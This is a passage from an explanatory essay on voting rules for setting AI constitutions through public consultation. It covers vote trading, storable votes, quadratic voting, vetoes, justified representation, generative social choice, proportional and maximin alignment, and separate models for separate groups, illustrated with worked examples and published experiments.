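The danger comes from a person who chooses the packages deliberately. Jones and colleagues took answers on 11 political issues from a 2020 survey of American voters and formed 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people. For each committee, they looked for the division into packages that would best serve someone who wanted the minority's position on every issue. This person could defeat the majority on more than half the issues in every committee, usually on seven or eight of the 11, and on ten in one committee.

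The study probably gives the manipulator more power than a real one would have. The manipulator knows exactly what each committee member wants, and the members vote honestly without noticing the manipulation. The researchers also removed everyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which left only about a tenth of the original sample. Jones and colleagues recommend that anyone with complete information about people's preferences use it to decide each issue separately.

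Separate votes take longer and can produce decisions that don't fit together. A legislature may vote to hire more teachers and then refuse to raise the taxes to pay for them. Participants in an AI consultation could approve one clause requiring a source for every claim and another requiring short answers. Jones and colleagues also warn that issue-by-issue voting might alienate minorities, who would get less from the legislative process. A single-subject rule allows related matters to stay together, but then somebody must decide what counts as one subject, and a heading like "responsible behaviour" could cover almost anything.

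A more basic problem for opponents of vote trading is that a single-subject rule stops people from trading through a package but gives them separate votes, which they can trade by promise. To remove the temptation to trade, Jones and colleagues assume that every issue matters equally to every voter. They leave open how packages and vote trading interact. Separating clauses can even make the outcome worse, as in the six-clause example when x is 6, where the blocs would have rejected the whole package.

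### Random selection and separate panels

Choosing participants by lottery makes it harder for trading partners to organise in advance. Nobody can run for a seat by promising to bargain for a particular group, and the members usually won't deal with one another again. Random selection does little to prevent trades after the members have met, and outside groups can propose deals to them once their names are known.

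A lottery can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random panel of 100 people has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none of its members, and a panel of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but they then have to decide which groups matter.

Using a separate panel for each issue removes a more important condition for trading, which is that the same person votes on more than one issue. If one panel decides clause 1 and another decides clause 2, a teacher on the first panel has no vote on clause 2 to give away. This prevents trades between individuals even if they know and trust each other. But a large organisation with members on both panels could still trade one panel's votes for the other's.

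The drawback of giving each issue to a separate panel is that nobody considers the constitution as a whole. Each panel can demand what it likes without giving anything up, and the results may conflict. Participants also can't show that they care more about one issue than another. A second body could reconcile the panels' decisions, but its members would decide several issues at once and could trade votes.

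The 2023 constitution exercise partly resembled separate panels, because each participant judged only a fraction of the statements. Two people who wanted to trade votes might not have seen the statements they needed, whatever the terms of participation may have said about deals. Future processes that ask every participant to vote on every clause would lose this incidental protection.

### What a ban gives up

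All these rules stop good trades along with bad ones. In the six-clause example, a ban that works perfectly leaves each bloc 2 worse off when x is 2 and 6 better off when x is 6. The organisers can't tell which case they are in unless they know how strongly people feel, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure.

Bans can also lead people to bargain in secret. If A and B have to hide their deal, C can't make B a better offer or warn others about the harm it would do. There will probably be fewer deals under a ban, as its supporters can argue, because secret deals are harder to arrange. But the remaining deals will tend to be between well-connected people, while newcomers and poorly organised groups obey the rule. Colorado's exception for lobbyists has a similar bias, since it lets legislators bargain with outsiders who have access to them.

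For an assembly of delegates, it might be better to permit trades if the partners disclose them before the vote and give other groups time to respond. C could then try to win B over, or at least explain what harm the deal would do. Disclosure would not help C if it had nothing B wanted, and it would not make A and B care about C's losses. The case for barring trades is much stronger in a large survey, where votes are supposed to show what people think and there are other ways to ask how much they care.

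## Rules that let voters show how much they care

Vote trading lets people act on how strongly they feel, but only if they can find a partner, and often at someone else's expense. A voting rule can instead let each participant give up influence on a clause that matters little to her in return for more influence on one that matters more, without needing a partner or relying on a promise.

Asking people how much they care would not be enough because, as Jones points out, voters have an incentive to call every issue extremely important. On a scale from −10 to 10, like the one in OpenAI's follow-up data, a participant who wanted more influence could rate everything she liked at 10. Three rules deal with this by giving each voter a limited budget.

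### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in the early 2000s. Each voter has one regular vote on every proposal, plus a stock of bonus votes to add wherever she likes. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example in which 55 people want three proposals to pass and 45 want all three to fail.

| Proposal | Value to each of the 55 if it passes | Value to each of the 45 if it fails | Total value of passing | Total value of failing |
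|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Under majority rule all three pass, although the third does more harm than good. Vote trading can't help the 45, because the 55 already win everything and have no reason to give up a vote. The usual defence of trading doesn't account for groups that lose on every issue.

Suppose everyone also has two bonus votes. If the 45 put all of theirs on proposal 3, they cast 135 votes against it. If the 55 use their bonus votes on proposal 1, proposal 3 gets only 55 votes in favor and fails. Each of the 55 then gets 5 instead of 6, each of the 45 gets 3 instead of 0, and the total benefit rises from 330 to 410. The 55 could pass proposal 3 by using 81 of their 110 bonus votes on it, but the remaining 29 would not be enough to pass either of the other proposals if the 45 put all their bonus votes against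 that one instead.

Casella and colleagues tested the rule on students at three American universities. Most committees had five members, with three always on one side and two on the other. Each member had two bonus votes and voted on two proposals in turn. The researchers paid members according to the results. A computer decided how much each proposal was worth to each member, from 1 to 100, and members didn't learn what the second proposal was worth to them until after the first vote.

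When everyone on the same side had the same values, the minority won 22 to 26 per cent of the votes, and its members earned 32 to 44 per cent as much as members of the majority. Under majority rule they would have earned nothing from the votes. When each person had different values, minorities of two won only about 15 per cent of the time, because they often spent their bonus votes on different proposals. Storable votes would therefore probably help a group such as blind users, who may agree on which clauses matter most, more than a minority whose members have different priorities.

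Everyone else lost little. Casella and colleagues measured a committee's total gain over deciding at random, as a share of the largest gain possible. Compared with majority rule, this share was 2 percentage points higher when people on the same side had the same values, and 10 points lower when their values differed. The theory predicted a rise of 7 points and a fall of 9.

However, the minorities in this experiment were large. With two proposals and two bonus votes, a minority whose members share the same priorities needs to be at least 40 per cent of the committee to win anything if both sides play well. Smaller minorities need more bonus votes and usually more proposals. They also need to concentrate their votes, since the rule gives the same results as majority voting if everyone spreads their votes evenly.

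*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used real voters' stated preferences to estimate the effect of a single bonus vote, and the results were also encouraging. A minority with particularly intense preferences would have had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When the minority won, total benefit rose in 85 to 95 per cent of cases.

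A related rule, cumulative voting, could help choose the members of an assembly. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give several to the same candidate. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports both effects in a laboratory experiment.

### A budget for calling things urgent

Storable votes do not generally produce the best possible result. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proved that a different budget can come very close if there are enough issues.

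In their simplest example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person prefers one of the options by either 1 or 2 units, and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. When the two disagree, the ideal rule would follow whoever cares more and toss a coin if they care equally. But with only one decision, both would always claim a preference of 2 units, so every disagreement would end in a coin toss.

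Suppose instead that they face many such decisions, and each person must report a strong preference for a on exactly a quarter of them, a mild preference for a on another quarter, and likewise for b. A person who exaggerates her preference on one decision must understate it on another.

If the other person's reports are spread evenly, a strong report wins 7/8 of the time, because it loses only to an opposite strong report, and only half the time. A mild report wins 5/8 of the time. The table shows what a person can expect from two decisions, one worth 2 to her and the other worth 1.

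| Behaviour | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | 2.25 |
| Honest reports under the budget | 2.375 |
| The strong and mild reports swapped | 2.125 |

Honesty is the best strategy here, and it leaves both people better off than an ordinary vote would. This requires no money and no comparison of one person's feelings with another's.

With few issues, however, the budget forces people to lie. With four decisions, a person has about a 9 per cent chance of holding exactly one preference of each kind. Someone with three strong preferences has to call one of them mild. As the number of decisions grows, the mix of preferences gets closer to the mix the budget requires, just as the share of heads approaches a half over many coin tosses. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate that the shortfall from the ideal result shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K,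 where K is the number of decisions. Going from four clauses to the 95 ideas in the 2023 public constitution would therefore cut the shortfall to about a fifth. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a technical bound in the original paper, but the main theorem still holds.

The assumptions are much harder to satisfy in a real consultation. The organiser must know how likely each participant is to hold each kind of preference. Each person's preference on one clause must be independent of her preferences on the others and of everybody else's preferences. Under a common budget, a person with several disabilities who cares strongly about almost every clause would have to describe half of her preferences as mild. The theory lets the organiser give her a different budget, but then everybody has a reason to ask for one.

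The rule also has a safeguard against coalitions, which makes any gain from coordinated lying disappear as the number of issues grows. If some participants' reports vary with another participant's more than chance would explain, the rule replaces the suspicious reports with random ones. But people who honestly share an interest would produce the same pattern. A group of teachers who all felt strongly about the clause on helping pupils could lose their say because they agreed with one another.

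### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting requires less advance knowledge of people's preferences. *Quadratic Vote Buying* (Weyl, 2013) proposed a version in which people buy votes with money and the organiser distributes each person's payment among the others. A collective alignment process could instead give every participant the same number of credits to spend across all the clauses, so that wealthier participants would have no extra influence.

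Casting v votes on a clause costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so a person will buy many votes only on clauses she cares a lot about.

More exactly, suppose that a clause is worth u to a voter, that each vote has a chance p of changing the result, and that a credit is worth c to her if she spends it elsewhere. She chooses v to maximise

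puv − cv²

One more vote brings an expected benefit of pu and costs about 2cv. She should therefore stop when the two are equal, at

v = pu / 2c

If p and c are the same for everyone, a person who cares twice as much casts twice as many votes. The total votes for and against a clause are then proportional to its total benefits and losses, so the clause passes only if the benefits are larger.

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) points out that only a quadratic cost leads people to cast votes in proportion to how much they care. If every vote cost the same, people would spend all their credits on the clause where each credit gained them the most. If v votes cost v³ credits, a person who cared four times as much would cast only twice as many votes.

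In the three-bloc example, A casts 5 votes for clause 1, B casts 2 against it and C casts x against it. The clause passes only when x is below 3, which is exactly when it does more good than harm. The same is true of the other five clauses, without any bloc having to trade votes.

This result assumes that voters care about changing the outcome rather than making a point, that they agree on p, and that p does not depend on how many votes a person casts. The last assumption is more plausible in a large electorate than in a small assembly, where a few votes can change the odds greatly. For the version with money, Lalley and Weyl (2014) proved in an earlier paper, also called *Quadratic Voting*, that the rule becomes fully efficient in large populations under standard conditions.

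Replacing money with a fixed budget makes the assumption about c more doubtful. The assumption holds across all six clauses because every bloc has the same mix of large and small stakes. But suppose only clauses 1 and 2 are on the ballot and each bloc has 29 credits. A casts 5 votes for clause 1 and 2 votes against clause 2, while B casts 5 votes for clause 2 and 2 votes against clause 1. C has nothing else to spend its credits on, so it casts about 3.8 votes against each clause whether x is 1 or 6. Both clauses fail, even when x is 1 and each would do more good than harm.

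A fixed budget therefore shows how much a person cares about one clause compared with the other clauses on the ballot, but not whether she cares more than someone else does. This limitation would have been a problem in the 2023 constitution exercise, where each participant saw only a fraction of the statements. A person who happened to see few that mattered to her could have spent a large budget on trivial ones.

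Whoever writes the ballot can also exploit the budget. A blind user with 90 credits can cast about 9.5 votes against a single threatening clause, but only about 5.5 against each of three.

### Why two people acting together can beat the rule

So far, A and B have voted separately. On clause 1, A gains 5 and B loses 2, so together they gain 3. If they act as one, each votes as though its gain were 3, and together they cast 6 votes for the clause. The clause now passes whenever x is below 6. When x is 4, for example, C is outvoted even though it loses 4 and A and B together gain only 3.

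A and B also spend fewer credits in total when they act together. Voting separately, they spent 25 and 4 credits for a net effect of 3 votes. Now they spend 9 each and have twice the effect.

The saving comes from the quadratic cost. One person pays v² credits for v votes, but if two people each cast half the votes, they pay (v/2)² + (v/2)², or v²/2, in total. Splitting the votes equally among n people divides the cost by n. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, while ten people with 10 credits each can buy almost 32 in total. Someone who registered ten accounts and split 100 credits among them would have the same advantage.

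This gives people a new reason to trade. Suppose one participant cares only about accessibility, another cares only about sources, and each has 100 credits. If they vote separately, each casts 10 votes for her own clause. If they trade, each spends 50 credits on each clause, and each clause gets about 14 votes, roughly 40 per cent more. With storable votes, they would gain nothing by exchanging bonus votes, because each could already put all of hers on her own clause.

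Either partner could still cheat by spending all 100 credits on her own clause. A secret ballot would hide this, just as it hides a broken vote trade.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, used approximations to study collusion and found that it typically makes quadratic voting less efficient, though only slightly in plausible cases. A post on the Overcoming Bias blog, *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, however, treats collusion as the most worrying problem with the rule. Weyl's result offers some reassurance about a large vote among strangers, but less about an assembly in which a few organised groups hold many of the seats, since each group could coordinate its members' spending.

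### Trying quadratic voting on AI behaviour

InclusiveAI, a project OpenAI funded in 2023, tried the rule on a question about image generators. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, half in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The study focused on people with visual impairments and people from the global South, two groups that developers seldom consult.

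Participants saw a picture OpenAI's DALL·E had produced from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They discussed stereotypes with a chatbot and then with one another, and voted on whether the developer should keep the current model, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. Two used quadratic voting, and two used what they called ranked voting, in which people divided tokens among the options and every token counted in full. Under each method, one condition gave everyone the same number of tokens, and the other gave 80 per cent of the tokens to 20 per cent of the people.

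The quadratic rule weakens the effect of such an unequal split. Each member of the favoured fifth had 16 times as many tokens as anyone outside it, but could buy only four times as many votes. If everybody spent all their tokens on one option, the favoured fifth would control half the votes under quadratic voting, compared with 80 per cent under the other method.

Sharma and colleagues report that different voting designs produced different winners, but the average shares of tokens show a smaller effect. Among 102 participants, tracking and applying users' preferences had the largest average share in all four conditions, at 30 to 34 per cent. The second-largest share went to flags or tags in both quadratic conditions and to more information about the user in both ranked ones. Average shares don't determine the winner, since people had different numbers of tokens and the quadratic rule counts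 square roots. The evidence that the voting method affected how people spent their tokens is also weak, because the effect lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for an interaction between the method and the token split.

Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic combination overall. Those who used quadratic voting also rated their method about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale, but they rated the process lower on participation and civil liberties. The researchers compared more than 20 ratings, so a few differences would probably have appeared by chance.

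A later experiment also had mixed results. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), 114 Americans used the same platform to decide how a model should describe a video of a presidential debate. "Provide more specific facts" received the largest average share of tokens in all four conditions. Average satisfaction was highest with quadratic voting and unequal tokens (4.17 out of 5) and lowest with quadratic voting and equal tokens (3.89). Some participants in both studies doubted that developers would act on the results.

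In both experiments, participants divided tokens among competing answers to a single question. The experiments did not test whether people would give up influence on one issue to gain it on another, which is the main purpose of a budget. They also did not measure collusion, although the InclusiveAI team acknowledged that quadratic voting creates an incentive for a black market in votes.

Quadratic voting still appears in more recent work on AI governance. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) includes it in a survey of methods for organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. The largest recent consultations, OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, did not use it.

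Designers who did use a budget for a whole constitution would have to decide how far a small group may concentrate its influence. Suppose 100 people have 95 credits each to spend on 95 principles, and everyone outside a small minority casts one vote on each principle. Under quadratic voting, a person who puts all their credits on one principle casts just under 10 votes, so a minority of ten could defeat the other 90 on that principle, but a minority of two would lose by about 20 votes to 98. If each credit instead bought one vote, the minority of two would win by 190 to 98. That would protect a tiny group with an urgent need, but it would also let any two determined people overrule everybody else until the others learned to concentrate their votes too.

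## Rules that guarantee minorities a share

With a budget of credits, a small group can win the clause it cares about most, but only if its opponents spend their credits elsewhere. With vote trading, it also needs a partner. Some researchers think nobody's protection should depend on such luck. They want the rule to guarantee that a minority can block what harms it or get a share of the outcome, whatever deals others make.

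### A majority that barely cares

The forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes the case with an extreme example. A very powerful AI works out what billions of people want and carries out whichever option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The AI would do so because that option beats all the others, even though the 51 per cent barely care.

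In ordinary politics, a majority with such a mild preference would leave the minority alone, because elected officials have limited powers and a government that turned on nearly half its population would risk a civil war. The AI in the example keeps the voting rule but removes these restraints on the majority.

One reply is to make the majority uncertain of winning. In proportional chances voting, a lottery settles each vote, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If people's delegates bargain as though this rule applied, they treat the 49 per cent as having a 49 per cent chance of getting their way. A majority that barely cares would drop its plan at once to avoid that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed setting a powerful AI's goals by a procedure of this kind.

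But the lottery gives more bargaining power to people who want to harm others. Suppose Bill thinks everybody else deserves to suffer. The worse the outcome he intends to vote for, the more the others will concede to change his vote, so a tiny group of determined fanatics could dominate the bargaining. Letting delegates vote only for options that leave nobody worse off does not solve the problem, because among billions of people every option, including doing nothing, leaves someone worse off.

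Adding up how much everyone cares can also fail. One method first rescales people's preferences so that each person's vary by the same amount across all the options. Suppose Bob values only one option and finds all the others equally worthless. Rescaling gives that option such a high value for him that he outvotes billions of people with more ordinary preferences.

A commenter on the post replied that nobody is likely to build such an AI, since developers would rather have one that follows instructions. The example also differs greatly from a vote on a chatbot's constitution, where the developer, the courts and rival products all limit what a majority can do. But a weaker version of the argument applies there, because a majority voting on a clause has no reason to consider how it will harm everyone else.

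### Vetoes and supermajorities

The simplest guarantee is to give each bloc a veto. A and B can then no longer pass clauses 1 and 2 at C's expense. Each of the six clauses fails on its own, because each harms two blocs. A package of all six gives every bloc 6 − 2x, so it passes only when x is below 3. That is also when the package does more good than harm, and the veto gets this result without anyone measuring how strongly the blocs feel.

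The result is this neat because the package treats the blocs alike and none of them bargains. When x is 2, the package is worth 2 to each bloc. C could refuse to sign unless the others accept a seventh clause, worth 2 to C and −1.5 to each of them. A and B would then get 0.5 each and C would get 4. A and B may well give in, since 0.5 is better than nothing, although the total benefit falls from 6 to 5. If they refuse and C is not bluffing, all three blocs lose the original package. Either A or B could hold out in the same way.

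A veto also protects whatever is already in force. Suppose x is 6 and the developer's draft contains clauses 1 and 2. These give A and B 3 each and C −12, so A and B will veto any proposal to remove both clauses. If the draft contains all six clauses, every bloc has −6 and all three would vote to remove them all together. But if they vote on one clause at a time, every clause stays, because each has a bloc that would lose 5 without it. If a developer writes the first draft and then requires unanimity for changes, the veto mostly protects the developer's own draft.

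A supermajority rule is a weaker veto. If a clause needs 80 per cent of 1,000 votes, any 201 people can block it, but a group of 150 cannot. The threshold doesn't depend on how much the blockers care, so 201 people with a slight preference can stop something that the other 799 badly need.

Bachmann and colleagues mention a more flexible idea, the proportional veto core, as a way to rule out AI designs that the public finds undesirable. Roughly, a group may strike out a share of the options equal to its share of the voters, so a tenth of the participants could strike out about two of 20 drafts. This protects small groups from the drafts they fear most without letting any of them block everything. However, it needs a long list of options, and whoever writes the list can fill it with near-copies of a draft that a minority would want to strike out.

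### Consensus across groups

The group-informed consensus score used with Polis multiplies the opinion groups' rates of agreement, which gives each group a softer kind of veto. If 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If 60 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.36.

The score ignores the groups' sizes, so one more supporter in a group of 100 raises the second statement's score nine times as much as one more in a group of 900. Anyone looking for votes to trade would therefore start with the small group, whose members would have more bargaining power than under a simple count.

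The score protects a group from statements it dislikes, but doesn't help it get something that only its members want. Suppose blind users are one of two groups, and 95 per cent of them want the model to describe every chart in words. If only 30 per cent of the other group agree, the statement scores 0.285 and loses to one that 60 per cent of each group find acceptable, which scores 0.36. A ranking based on this score will tend to favour principles that few people object to, which would often have been adopted anyway.

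### Electing a committee of principles

A minority needs a claim to part of the list of principles if it is to get something of its own. Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing a constitution the way a committee is elected, with values or principles as the candidates and the winners making up the constitution. They point out that the procedure behind the 2023 public constitution offers no formal guarantees, while research on committee elections has produced many.

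The basic guarantee is justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced. Suppose n people are choosing k principles, and each person marks the ones she supports. A group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of the k places. If everyone in such a group supports the same principle, the final list must include a principle that at least one of them supports.

For example, 100 people might be choosing ten principles, with 80 supporting one set of ten and the other 20 supporting a different ten. If the ten principles with the most votes win, all ten will be the majority's. Under justified representation, any ten people who agree have a claim to representation, so at least one of the minority's principles must be chosen. The majority cannot remove that claim by trading votes among themselves, and the minority does not need to trade votes to secure it.

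One place out of ten is still only half of what the 20 would get in proportion to their numbers. The condition would also allow a list with nine of the minority's principles and one of the majority's. Stronger versions, such as extended justified representation, address this. Under that rule, if a group is big enough for two places and agrees on two principles, at least one member must support at least two principles on the list.

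A longer list of principles protects smaller groups. With 1,002 participants and 95 principles, as in the 2023 exercise, any 11 people who support the same principle would have a claim to representation. With ten principles, it would take 101. Those 11 people could be a disabled minority with an urgent need, or they could want something that the other 991 find repugnant. Justified representation treats both groups the same because it depends only on what people support, not on what they oppose.

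In the three-bloc example, suppose the constitution must contain exactly three of the six clauses. Choosing clauses 1, 3 and 6 gives each bloc one clause it wants, so every bloc has its fair share. But each bloc is also harmed by the other two clauses, and finishes with 3 − x. When x is 6, each bloc is 3 worse off than it would be with no constitution.

Politicians with opposite views can argue after an election, but principles take effect as written. A proportional list might well have included both of the rival statements on the common good and individual liberty that the 2023 exercise rejected. The model would then have had to choose between them in every conversation where they conflicted.

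### Letting a model write the statements

In an ordinary committee election, people can choose only among candidates that somebody has already put forward. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, remove this limit by having a language model write new statements. The model does two jobs. It predicts how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and it writes the statement that a group of a chosen size would like best. To represent n people with k statements, the process runs as follows:

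1. Each person answers questions about the topic in her own words.
2. The model looks for the statement that can win the strongest agreement from some group of n/k people, judged by the least satisfied member of the group.
3. The statement goes on the list, and the n/k people who like it most leave the pool.
4. The process repeats steps 2 and 3 with the remaining people until the list has k statements.

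Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model does both jobs perfectly, the list satisfies a stricter condition that they call balanced justified representation. Let uᵢ(α) be how well statement α captures person i's view. It must be possible to assign each person i to a statement ω(i) on the list, with n/k people per statement (give or take rounding), so that no group S, statement α and threshold θ satisfy all of these:

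- S has at least n/k members.
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every member of S.
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every member of S.

In other words, if a group is big enough to deserve a statement and some statement would serve all its members better than θ, their assigned statements cannot all fall short of θ. The limit of n/k people per statement keeps the list proportional. Suppose two thirds of the people hold one view and a third hold another. A list of three that gives the larger group one statement and the smaller group two satisfies ordinary justified representation. It fails the balanced version because the larger group's single statement can represent only half its members.

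A language model can read only a limited number of opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if people's opinions could form any pattern, a process that reads the opinions of only an eighth of the population at a time may need exponentially many attempts. Real opinions probably have more structure. If they vary along a limited number of dimensions, random samples are enough, and the required sample size does not grow with the population.

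In the first trial, 100 US residents wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and the process reduced their answers to five statements, mostly about privacy, user control and truthfulness. In a second sample of 100 people, 75 said that a statement on the list captured their opinion perfectly, and another 18 said one mostly did. The topic may have made such high agreement easier to reach than usual, because few people object to better data security.

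Predictions about individuals were less accurate. Fish and colleagues tested them with 100 people who had each rated five statements about abortion from 0 to 6. The model used a person's written views and four of their ratings to predict the fifth, with an average error of 0.93 points. When two actual ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 87 per cent of the time. In a real process, some people would therefore end up with a statement they like less than the model predicted, without having voted on it.

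In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a version of the guarantee that allows for such errors. As the errors grow, a group has to be larger, and its grievance stronger, before it has a claim. They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, nine tenths of the text must go to the nine, whereas two statements of equal length would have suggested an even split. In tests on drug reviews and on a Polis discussion about improving a city, their system, using GPT-4o, did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

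*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. It produces a list of statements, while most comparable systems write a single statement for everybody to endorse. The guarantee covers only this summary of opinion, and the statements on the list may contradict one another. Someone must still turn them into rules for a model, and a minority that has a fifth of the list is not guaranteed a fifth of the influence at that stage.

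### Proportional answers

Proportionality can also apply directly to a model's answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose two conditions. Let w be the share of evaluators who like a particular answer best, and let π be the probability that the model gives that answer. Population-proportional alignment requires that, for every answer,

π / w ≥ α

where α is greater than zero and at most 1. If α is 1, every group gets its full share of the answers. If α is 0.5, every group gets at least half of it.

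The other condition, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. However a group with share w misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite answer must not exceed

γ₁w + γ₂

where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. This means that a group can make the model give its favourite answer every time only if the group is the whole population. Standard RLHF fails both conditions when the developer pushes the model all the way to the top score, since a majority of 51 per cent then gets every answer.

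A developer usually has comparisons between pairs of answers and does not know who likes which answer best. Kim and colleagues get around this with an upper limit. Everybody who likes answer A best also prefers it in each comparison, so their share cannot be larger than A's worst result against any rival. Their algorithm finds this worst result, u, for every answer, and sets each answer's probability to its u divided by the sum of all of them. Applied to the 23 voters who ranked A, B and C earlier, it gives these figures:

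| Answer | Share who rank it first | Worst result, u | Probability under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 35% (against C) | 28% |
| B | 39% | 48% (against A) | 38% |
| C | 26% | 43% (against B) | 34% |

A's supporters do worst, with 79 per cent of their proportional share. In general, every group gets at least its proportional share divided by the sum of the u values, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons alone. With only two answers, each group gets exactly its proportional share, so the 60 raters who wanted a blunt answer would get 60 per cent and the 40 who wanted a gentle one would get 40 per cent.

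The guarantee is weaker when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share for all populations, where M is the number of answers. With ten answers, the ceiling is 20 per cent of a group's share. The limit on lying is also loose, and can be as high as 59 per cent for a group with 30 per cent of the population.

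A developer that asks people for their first choices can avoid the estimate by using a random dictatorship, which meets both conditions perfectly. The rankings from OpenAI's 2025 exercise are enough to do this.

Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a random film 78 per cent of the time, but at least one group got none of its share. They preferred the proportional algorithm's recommendations to a random film only 60 per cent of the time, but even the worst-served group got 49 per cent of its share. An adjustable setting moves the result between these extremes. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee each group a share and always choose the option that beats all others by majority.

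The gains were smaller when Kim and colleagues trained a small language model. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got about 9 per cent of its share, compared with nothing under DPO, a common alternative to RLHF that does not use a separate reward model. On ordinary prompts, the worst-served group's share rose from 38 to 50 per cent when the groups differed over style, but only from 13 to 14 per cent when they differed over the level of expertise. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in place of human evaluators and treat these results as initial evidence.

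It is also unclear whether people want proportional answers. Users who prefer gentleness and users who prefer bluntness would both get a gentle reply 40 per cent of the time, at random. Asking them which they want would serve both better, though the random split may be fair on average. On a question about dangerous information, disclosing everything in 5 per cent of answers because 5 per cent of people favour full disclosure would defeat the purpose of having a rule.

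### Serving the worst-off group

Maximin rules aim at welfare instead of shares. The developer estimates how well each possible model would serve each group, and chooses the model that maximises the lowest of these values:

max over models of (min over groups g of U_g)

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a maximin rule for language models in 2024. In the three-bloc example, a maximin rule rejects A and B's deal because the deal leaves C with −2x. It adopts all six clauses when x is 2 and none when x is 6. The table compares this rule with other ways of deciding the six clauses and shows what each bloc gets, which is the same for all three.

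| Rule | x = 2 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each clause, no trading | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote, every pair trades | 2 | −6 |
| Unanimity on the full package | 2 | 0 |
| Committee of three, one clause wanted by each bloc | 1 | −3 |
| Lottery among the blocs' favourite packages (average) | 0.67 | −2 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 |

Here the two rules that guarantee each bloc a share of the clauses do worse than the two based on each bloc's overall gain or loss. Maximin also has no holdouts, because the blocs don't vote on the package. But the developer has to know x and compare one bloc's losses with another's. A bloc that exaggerates its losses will get more of what it wants, which is the problem voting budgets were meant to solve.

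Maximin can also give a very small group too much protection. Suppose everyone has 0 without a clause, and the clause would be worth 10 to each of 95 people and −1 to each of the other five. Maximin rejects the clause because it lowers the smallest value from 0 to −1. Proportional rules avoid this because a group's influence depends on its size, but for the same reason they give little protection to five people who stand to lose a great deal.

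### Separate models for separate groups

If no single model suits everyone, there could be several. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. The split could follow existing groups, with each country training a model on its own citizens' feedback, or the developer could collect everyone's feedback first and then group people who agree. A dissatisfied group might also leave and build its own system, and a credible threat to do so could win it better terms from the majority even if it stays.

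Suppose each of the three blocs has its own model with the two clauses it wants. If a model affects only the people who use it, every bloc gets 10 whatever x is. But if C still bears the harm from A's and B's models, and likewise for the others, each bloc gets 6 − 2x, the same as if all six clauses had passed. Separate models therefore work well for disagreements about tone or religious commentary. They help much less with disagreements about political persuasion or dangerous information, where most of the harm falls on people who never chose the model.

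Conitzer and colleagues see other drawbacks to giving groups separate models. Doing so may divide people unnecessarily, and the US federal government could hardly run two systems with different values for the same citizens. Models with competing goals may also conflict, and a small or poor group may be unable to pay for a good model of its own.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* takes the idea further and argues that each person needs real influence over any goals an AI adopts about them. In its example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop enjoying it, and everyone feels equally strongly, so an AI that does what the group wants will change Dave. The post concludes that no such AI is safe for individuals, however it combines their preferences. Knuckle-cracking is an easy case because it concerns Dave alone. Most clauses of a constitution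 concern many people at once, so giving each of them a decisive say would again let holdouts block agreement.

### Who defines the groups?

A common objection to all these guarantees is that somebody has to decide which groups receive them. That decision can change the result even when no one changes a vote. Suppose 60 per cent of each of two groups agree with one statement, and 50 per cent of each agree with another. Multiplying the two groups' shares gives the first statement a consensus score of 0.36 and the second 0.25. The software then splits the second group into equal halves. If the first statement has the support of everyone in one half and 20 per cent of the other, its score falls to 0.6 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.12. If the second has 50 per cent support in both halves, it scores 0.125 and moves ahead.

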